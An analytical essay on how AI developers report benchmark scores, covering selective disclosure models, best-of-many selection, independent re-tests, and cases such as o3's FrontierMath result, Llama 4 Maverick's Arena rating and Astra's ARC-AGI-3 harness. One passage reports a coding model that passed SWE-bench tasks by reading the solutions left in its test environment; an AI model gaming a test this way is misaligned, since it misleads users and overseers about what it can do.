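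This helps to explain why developers stop reporting saturated benchmarks. The GPQA Diamond scores in the Astra tables, for example, run only from 92.6% to 96.0%. If readers know that frontier models' scores are spread evenly across that range, they will assume that an unreported score is about 94.3%, which is only 1.7 points below the best model's score. No developer would then report a score if doing so were more trouble than a 1.7-point improvement is worth. Readers have little reason to value even those 1.7 points, since *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that gaps near the ceiling often make no difference in use. A missing score on a saturated test is therefore hardly any evidence of weakness, because developers of strong and weak models have the same reason to omit it.

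The cost is less clear for a test that still separates models. Running one can be expensive. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. A developer pays that money before it knows the result, so the expense may explain why some scores don't exist, but adding an existing score to a table costs almost nothing.

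Security risk is a better example of a drawback of publishing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' disclosures about their chemical and biological tests against a reporting checklist. It suggests that some developers may leave out examples for fear of revealing dangerous information, and recommends that they give the full details to an independent party instead. That fear is a good reason to withhold test questions, but a weaker reason to withhold a percentage score.

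### When there may be no score

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In his model, as Smith presents it, a manager may have no information and can't prove this to investors. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent, and investors can't distinguish him from one with no news.

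Suppose that model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer has a 50% chance of having no score for its model, and that publishing a score is free. Out of 200 developers, 100 have no score, and their models have an average quality of 50. The other 100 have scores, but those with scores below some threshold T don't publish them. There are T of these developers, and their models have an average quality of T/2.

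The silent group therefore has 100 + T members, with a total quality of 100 × 50 + T × T/2. A developer at the threshold must do equally well by publishing T or by taking the silent group's average, so

T = (5,000 + T²/2) / (100 + T).

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

Developers with scores below about 41 therefore withhold them, and readers can't tell these developers from those with no score. About 141 of the 200 developers report nothing, but only 41 of them (29%) are hiding a low score, and the rest have none to report. A missing score is still bad news, because it lowers a reader's best guess from 50 to 41.

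The answer changes a lot if developers almost always run the test. If there is only a 10% chance that no score exists, the threshold falls to 24, and 68% of the silent developers are hiding a low result. A missing score should therefore worry readers more when they have good reason to think the developer has one.

HealthBench Hard is missing from GPT-5.4's professional and academic tables. This is more suspicious than most gaps, because OpenAI had already run the test on GPT-5 and could easily have run it again. But if the post's readers didn't care about medical questions, OpenAI had little reason to include even a good score. A result for GPT-5.4 would be much better evidence than either argument.

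Some gaps are less suspicious. India's government has chosen 12 organisations to build AI models, and Agarwal and Jain found that only one, Sarvam AI, had published results across several subjects. Some of the others had not publicly released a model, so an outsider has little reason to assume they were hiding bad scores.

Gaps in a competitor's column are even harder to interpret. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash has many dashes in the Astra tables, which OpenAI compiled. A dash there may mean that Google withheld a score, or only that OpenAI didn't find one or chose not to run the test itself.

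### How well the theory fits AI releases

Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth and that buyers can check their statements for free. The first assumption is roughly right for AI if outright fraud is as rare as Chan thought, but the second is much too strong. Anyone who pays for access can test a model, but they can't repeat a developer's test exactly without knowing the settings, which developers rarely publish in full. Buyers may not fully believe a score they can't check, and developers of good models would then gain less by publishing.

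The theory also assumes that buyers are suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with an experiment where one player could choose whether to show private information to another. Informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback.

This kind of mistake can badly mislead buyers. In the first example, where every developer has a score and publishing is free, suppose that buyers always value a model with no published score at 50. Every developer whose model is below 50 then withholds its score. Those models have an average quality of only 25, so buyers overrate them by 25 points on average. Buyers of AI models probably get less feedback than players in a repeated game, because buyers seldom learn what the missing score was. A laboratory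 game is much simpler than a purchasing decision. A large company can also run its own tests, but casual readers of release posts don't have that protection.

Another assumption is that developers always want to publish a higher score. This may not hold for tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score can attract regulators as well as customers. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to do something that harms the firm. The firm may then withhold its best and worst results and publish only the middling ones. A missing score on a hacking test could therefore mean that the AI model did very well. However, OpenAI did publish Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench.

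Finally, Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, to make the temptation to hide bad news as strong as possible. AI developers sell to the same customers year after year, and can benefit from a reputation for candour. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests reputation and the fear of lawsuits as possible reasons.

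Developers publish disappointing scores too, as OpenAI did when it listed Astra well behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI may have been candid, or it may have published the score because readers might have assumed an even worse one if it had left the row blank, as the unravelling argument suggests. So one unflattering score does not show that a developer would publish a very bad one.

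### How true scores can make a misleading table

Published scores can also mislead readers, even if each one is true. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, with a true average of 70%, and publishes only the best result. Luck makes the results vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 67% and 73%. The best of ten such results is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations (about 4.6 points) above the true average, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 74.6%. A competitor that tests an equally good model once can expect to publish 70%.

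| Number of results to choose from | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so a developer can get a misleading lead without a large or deliberate search. The table's figures apply to results that vary independently. If the ten versions tend to get the same questions right by luck, the gain is smaller.

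*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of this kind of selection in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. These models' scores can depend on how their instructions are worded. The researchers tried many instructions and compared the resulting scores with those developers had reported. For most models, the reported score was above the model's median score across these instructions, whereas we'd expect this for about half of them if developers had picked instructions at random. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but stresses that it breaks no rules and may be unintentional, because a developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development. Doing so may even be reasonable if the developer trained the model to expect that instruction. The finding is also about a different kind of model from Astra or Claude, although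 their developers make similar choices about settings.

A developer can also choose which model's score to report for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that Meta's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If he is right, each score could be accurate for some version of Llama 4 even though no single version could achieve them all.

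The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose two equally good models take a large number of tests. Each leads on half of them, and the gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the tests on which its model leads, its model will be ahead in every row of the table, by an average of 2.4 points. Here the gaps needn't come from luck, because one model may really be better at coding and the other at interpreting images. The table would then be a fair guide to coding but a poor guide to which model is better overall.

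Milgrom analysed a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A reader of the GPT-5.4 post could apply the same rule to its five headline benchmarks.

The rule is much less useful if the reader doesn't know how many results there were to choose from. Five good scores are impressive if the developer ran six tests, but might be luck if it ran 50. Milgrom mentioned the case where buyers can't verify the number of results as a promising topic but didn't explore it. Readers of release posts are usually in that position, because developers rarely list all the tests they ran.

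### Reported and unreported benchmarks compared

If developers favour benchmarks that flatter their models, models should do better on the benchmarks in release posts than on comparable ones that are left out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested this using its statistical method for combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single estimate of capability. It estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that AI labs had reported and once from benchmarks the labs had not reported.

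The researchers searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They classified a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of the eight labs had ever reported a result on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers excluded benchmarks created before 2024 to make the two groups more alike. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models.

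The models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year over the whole period studied, so the difference equals a little under three months of progress. At the faster pace of 0.689 units a year that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, it equals about two months.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. The average was 0.22, which means that random groups produced a gap at least as big about a fifth of the time. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, so this was not statistically significant evidence that labs had optimised for the benchmarks they report or chosen them strategically.

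The result counts against the idea that published benchmarks exaggerate progress by years, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. As a rough estimate, if the random gaps followed a bell curve, the data would be equally compatible with no gap and with a true gap of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress.

The definition of "optimized-for" may also have hidden part of the effect. If Mistral reported a benchmark once, Ho and colleagues would count it as optimized-for when judging OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI had never used it. Mixing benchmarks that a lab cares about with ones it ignores would tend to shrink the measured gap. Differences in subject could widen or narrow the gap. The unreported benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' collection include creative writing and a factory-building video game, which labs may neglect because few customers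 ask for them.

The source of the scores is a more basic limitation. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, acknowledges that developers might publish only their best results. To reduce this bias, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. It uses developers' own reports mainly for older benchmarks, which this test excluded. The test can therefore show whether models are unusually good at the kinds of benchmark that labs advertise, but not how often a developer ran a benchmark, disliked the result and left it out of a release post.

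Google DeepMind funded the research, employs the other two authors, and was one of the eight labs studied, so a finding of no significant gap suits it. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the result, since the authors have published their code and anyone can rerun the analysis with a different definition or newer benchmarks. Newer data would be especially useful because the paper is from December 2025, before developers adopted many of the benchmarks they now feature.

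The paper also includes results that outsiders got on GeoBench, a benchmark that none of the eight labs had reported. It uses images and scores models on naming the right country. Several Claude models did worse on it than their general capability would predict, which fits the suspicion that missing scores are bad. But Gemini models did better than predicted, and Google hadn't reported the benchmark either.

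## Are the scores that developers do report accurate?

A published score can mislead readers even if it wasn't fabricated. The developer may have tested a different model from the one it sells, or run the test under conditions that the label doesn't mention. The number itself can also be wrong. The simplest check is for an outsider to run the same benchmark on the released model and compare the results.

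### Eight science scores

Epoch AI made this comparison for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself, and compared its own result with the one the developer published.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
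| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far Epoch's own score is likely to be off by chance. Epoch divided each gap by the standard error to get a z-score. For Claude Opus 4.1, this is 1.7 / 3.2, or 0.53. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, since luck alone produces such values only 5% of the time. All eight z-scores were between −1 and 1. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

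The test could only have caught large overstatements. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The test would have missed an overstatement of that size about half the time, and smaller ones more often. The gaps in the table lean slightly towards overstatement, with six of the eight favouring the developer and an average gap of 0.7 points.

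The Mistral row doesn't belong in this calculation, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that row, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Given Epoch's standard errors, and assuming the errors are independent, the results are compatible with developers understating their scores by about 1 point on average, overstating them by about 3, or anything in between.

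That range is probably too wide. Epoch's standard errors are about as big as they would be if the benchmark's 198 questions were a random sample from a larger pool. But the developers asked their models the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions cancels out when the scores are compared. If developers published their models' individual answers, readers could compare them and detect much smaller differences.

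A 3-point overstatement would matter a great deal in a ranking, because the six models in the Astra tables are all within 3.4 points of each other on GPQA Diamond. It would hardly affect a judgment about whether a model knows any science.

Epoch's comparison also can't detect contamination. If a model had learned the answers in training, its scores would be inflated in both the developer's test and Epoch's, so they would still agree. Epoch warns that its result may not apply to other benchmarks, and GPQA is unusually easy to repeat because the model only has to choose one of four answers.

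### A larger comparison

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) covered more benchmarks and found a bigger gap. Sam Donahue, a fellow at SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared developers' scores with independent ones for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American developers.

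Most of the developers' scores came from LLM Stats, a site that collects them, and most of the independent ones from Artificial Analysis. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the project paired them. The sites use different names for the same model, so a language model sorted the names into groups and rated its confidence in each match. If the rating was below 0.85, the language model repeated the task three times, and the project accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. The project then checked whether each pair of scores came from the same version of the benchmark and a similar test set-up. When the set-up wasn't recorded, a language model judged whether the scores were comparable. Developers rarely publish their settings, so it must often have had little information to use. Only 15 benchmarks had enough pairs to study.

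There are other reasons to treat the 5-point figure with caution. The methods page gives the example of a model that scored 83.7% in its developer's test and 83.5% in an independent one, and calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, which can't be right if the average is 5.0 points. The gaps are skewed, so a minority of very large ones may account for much of the average. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method. One of the serious ones is that the choice of which variant to compare is biased towards reasoning models. If a developer tested a version that reasons at length and an independent tester used a quicker one, the gap between their scores would not be evidence that the developer exaggerated.

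The direction of the gap is more credible than its size, because Epoch's comparison tends in the same direction. But mistakes by the independent testers may account for some of the gap.

### Why honest testers disagree

Outsiders often rent access to openly available models from hosting companies. To study how benchmark scores vary, Epoch AI ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and some cut answers off early.

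Epoch deliberately exaggerated these differences by marking a question wrong if the request still failed after three retries, which it doesn't do for the scores it normally publishes. But nearly all these faults lower scores, so a developer that runs its own model on its own machines will tend to get a higher score than an outsider, even if both are careful and honest. Epoch found that hosts made more errors with newer models, so independent scores are least reliable soon after a launch, when most people are looking for them.

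The harness can also change scores substantially, especially in agentic tests. Epoch found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, by up to 15. The best published score on that benchmark rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. A reader comparing two models tested with different harnesses could easily mistake the effect of the harness for a year of progress.

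Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to how they are run. Epoch gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss the GPQA Diamond questions with various prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. This difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the test with identical settings, so chance may explain much of the six-point range. A developer could still choose a flattering result, because a single genuine run could produce a score from either end of the range.

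OpenAI's footnotes to the Astra post describe several choices that affect comparisons. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow the project's conventions and avoid creating unnecessary test files. OpenAI says that it did not tune the message for the benchmark and that Codex, its coding product, uses a similar one. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the test, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 64.9%. We don't know how much the message helped, or whether Claude would have gained from a similar one. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, the Claude scores in OpenAI's table come from a version of the test that Anthropic had changed in three ways.

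A developer may also leave out part of a test. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it had trouble with the software environments. If the missing problems were typical, leaving them out made no difference to the scores. In the worst case, the models would have failed all 23, and a score of 70% on the 477 problems would have been about 67% on the full 500.

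Sometimes a score correctly counts the tasks passed, but the model cheated. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. The test environment mistakenly contained each project's full edit history, including later changes, and the model read the solutions there. The result attracted a lot of attention before the explanation came out.

### The o3 that nobody could buy

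In December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, months before releasing it. The company said o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own results on 18 April 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the released o3 had scored only about 10%.

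Chance can't explain a 15-point gap on a benchmark with about 300 problems, where a score of 10% has a standard error of less than 2 points. Epoch used an updated set of problems, which may explain part of the gap. In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI says the company optimised the released model for speed and practical use, so its results could differ from those of the version demonstrated in December.

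Other evidence supports Zhou's account. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes tests of the December preview on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits. ARC Prize verified both scores, so the preview was a strong system if someone paid for enough computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse.

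Critics also had reason to distrust the FrontierMath score because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before it announced o3. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

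These arrangements were bad practice, but contamination doesn't explain the gap well. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, the released version would probably have done well too, and contamination in FrontierMath wouldn't explain why o3 also got worse at ARC Prize's puzzles. The 25% was probably a correct score for a system that customers never received, and that mismatch was the main fault.

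Some of this has since changed. OpenAI published Astra's scores on the day it began releasing the model, so outsiders could soon test it. Epoch now discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, in notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The disclosure informs readers of the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

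### The chattier Maverick

LMArena, now usually called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a request and pick the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417. The announcement, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, attributed this rating to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download.

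LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers that people had compared. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). LMArena added the public version to its rankings, where it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

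Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating the scores. The dispute is partly about what counts as manipulation. The 1417 rating didn't require fake votes, and Meta disclosed that it belonged to an experimental version. But Meta used the rating to advertise a product that performed much worse. The main problem was that the model tested was not the one being advertised, and the label added to the problem because only a careful reader would understand it.

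Epoch got 67.0% when it tested Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 69.8% Meta reported. This was the largest gap in a developer's favour among the eight models, but it was within the margin of error and far too small to suggest that Meta had made the score up. Yann LeCun's later remark that Meta's results were "fudged a little bit" therefore doesn't seem to apply to every Llama 4 score.

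Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). A developer that does this can publish the best rating and withhold the rest. If 27 equally good versions get ratings that vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the average. Under the chess formula, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small advantage that might be enough to overtake a close rival.

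If the versions really differ in quality, the gain can be larger. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best would be about 60 points above average and win 59% of votes against an average version. Releasing that version would be ordinary product development, and customers would get most of the advertised quality, losing only the part due to luck. Releasing a different version would mislead them much more.

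LMArena responded to the Maverick case by promising to update its policies to prevent the same confusion from happening again. This puts some of the responsibility on the leaderboard, which is sensible because LMArena knows which version it tested and most readers don't.

### Two scores for Astra

The dispute over Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, is different because the tested model and the score were both correct. OpenAI's release post lists Astra at 99.9%, with Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% in the same row. But Astra used OpenAI's memory features, whereas Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

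ARC Prize tested Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, and it cost less to run. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the memory features reduced the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by 49%.

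The table also explains a small change in the published score. The draft post that OpenAI sent journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize measured the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI's post says that its scores are the best at any effort level, so the company probably just switched to the better of the two.

OpenAI's row implies that Astra gained 92 points over Sol, which exaggerates the improvement. With the standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. When both models have the memory features, the gain seems to be about 60 points, since OpenAI measured Sol at 38.3% with them in July. That estimate is rough, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a set that it doesn't publish. The public games seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and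 7.8% on the unpublished ones with the standard harness. Astra was a huge improvement over Sol by any of these comparisons.

OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use and doesn't target the benchmark. This is a reasonable defence of the 99.9%, since any developer who pays for access can use the same features, as TNW points out. But OpenAI describes only Astra's set-up in the footnote and doesn't say that Sol's score came from a different one. It knew that the difference mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published an article showing that the same settings tripled Sol's score. OpenAI may not have had a result for Sol on the unpublished games with those settings, but it could have said in the footnote that the set-ups differed.

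The problem was therefore the label, which misled specialists as well as casual readers. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Rival models can also benefit from a custom harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with one that Nvidia built, but had scored 30.2% without it.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference, so readers can pick the result that suits their purpose.

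The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run all the benchmarks in release posts. It observes that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already run some tests after launch, but people mostly cite other numbers. Independent testing would help with cases like o3, where outsiders couldn't use the advertised version. It wouldn't have been enough for Astra, because ARC Prize measured both of the model's scores and OpenAI chose which one to put in its table.

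### Scores that changed on launch day

Some of the numbers in the Astra post changed within hours, which caused a separate argument. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and then put it back. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found several differences. The table below adds the figures from a later version of the post.

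| Result | First archived copy | About three hours later | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (recent flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Most of these changes made Astra look better while they lasted. Halving its reported hallucination rate made it appear almost five times as reliable as Sol instead of about three times, and the new FrontierMath scores widened its lead over both Sol and Claude. The change to Sol's ExploitBench score, however, made Astra's lead look smaller. Two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional went up by 1.5 and 1.9 points and stayed up.

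OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. That variation is plausible for the mathematics scores. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 problems, on which Claude's ten-point drop would be only four problems. The explanation is less reassuring for the hallucination rate, where a change of about two points halved the reported number of errors. OpenAI said it might reverse the ExploitBench change because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't use.

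Confusion seems a better explanation than deliberate deception. Separate research teams calculate the results and send them to a central team for publication, and a company that wanted to inflate its scores would not normally restore the old ones so soon. But a release post gets the most attention on launch day, and anyone who copied the figures that evening has a more flattering set than OpenAI now gives.

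Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late revisions normal, but would like developers to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI keeps a log of such changes for Astra's system card, but Forlini had to use the Internet Archive to reconstruct the changes to the release post.

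## What can a model's name tell an outsider?

A benchmark score belongs to one version of a model, but customers and journalists mostly know models by their product names. Developers choose these names, and no industry standard specifies how much a model must change before it gets a new name.

### When a higher number meant a bigger model

The number in OpenAI's GPT series used to be a rough guide to how much computing power went into training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI historically used around 100 times as much for each new whole number. An increase of half a number should then mean about ten times as much, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, roughly fitted that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 18 times as many as GPT-4's.

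GPT-5 broke the pattern six months later. Epoch estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the figure for GPT-4 but a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend.

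Epoch attributes the change to a shift in the balance between two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and post-training, in which the developer improves how it behaves and reasons. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computing power on pre-training as on post-training. New post-training methods then made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had no time to apply these methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. The smaller model beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, so the higher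 number still indicated a better model but no longer a bigger one.

OpenAI's version numbers had already stopped following release order. It released GPT-4.1 less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, and the two scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, on a scale where the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

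OpenAI had a separate "o" series of reasoning models. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, 13 points higher than the previous month's GPT-4o snapshot. An outsider could not have guessed this gap from the names.

### How much is one step worth?

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI raised the version number by 0.1 each time. The table gives the ECI scores from two editions of Epoch AI's data, with the changes calculated from unrounded scores.

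| Model | Released | ECI, data to June 2026 | Change | ECI, data of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | −0.2 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | +3.9 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | +2.1 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | +0.4 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | +2.4 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
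| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | | | 161.1 | +2.4 |

An increase of 0.1 in the version number came with anything from no measurable gain to a gain of almost four points. The time between releases doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each came four weeks after their predecessors, yet their measured gains differed. The smallest changes may be due to chance. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 148.6 to 150.8, so there is no good evidence that it was worse than GPT-5. We also can't tell from the data whether GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.3 Codex.

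The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex is 2.1 points in one edition and 2.9 in the other, so anyone comparing two models should take both scores from the same edition.

Anthropic's Claude Opus models show even more variation. These figures come from the September data.

| Model | Days since the previous one | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | | 143.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 144.4 | +1.4 |
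| Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 150.0 | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 155.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 161.6 | +3.9 |

Opus 4.6 gained about five times as much over its predecessor as Opus 4.7 did, although the interval was almost the same and both numbers rose by 0.1. The move to a new whole number, from 4.8 to 5, brought a smaller gain than the move from 4.5 to 4.6. But Anthropic skipped three numbers before Opus 4.5, which made the largest gain in the series, so an outsider can learn something from the names.

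The ECI is a limited measure of these steps because Epoch gives each model a single score, regardless of reasoning effort, and a score for general capability may not reflect an improvement in price, speed or one kind of work. For example, GPT-5.4 may have been a worthwhile update for office workers even if its ECI score hardly changed.

### Names for tiers

OpenAI changed its naming system with GPT-5.6, which it sold as Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number identifies a model's generation, while the three names stand for lasting levels of capability that can advance at different times. The order of the levels is clear from the price of a million output tokens, which was $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna.

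Epoch's scores follow the same order, at 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. OpenAI had advertised Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and GPT-5.5's score of 158.7 supports the claim about performance. But Luna scored below GPT-5.5 despite its higher version number. Other suffixes can mark much wider gaps. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick replies, scored only 143.6, which is 15 points below GPT-5.5 and also below the original GPT-5. An outsider who hears that a product runs on "GPT-5.5" therefore can't tell which version it uses without asking.

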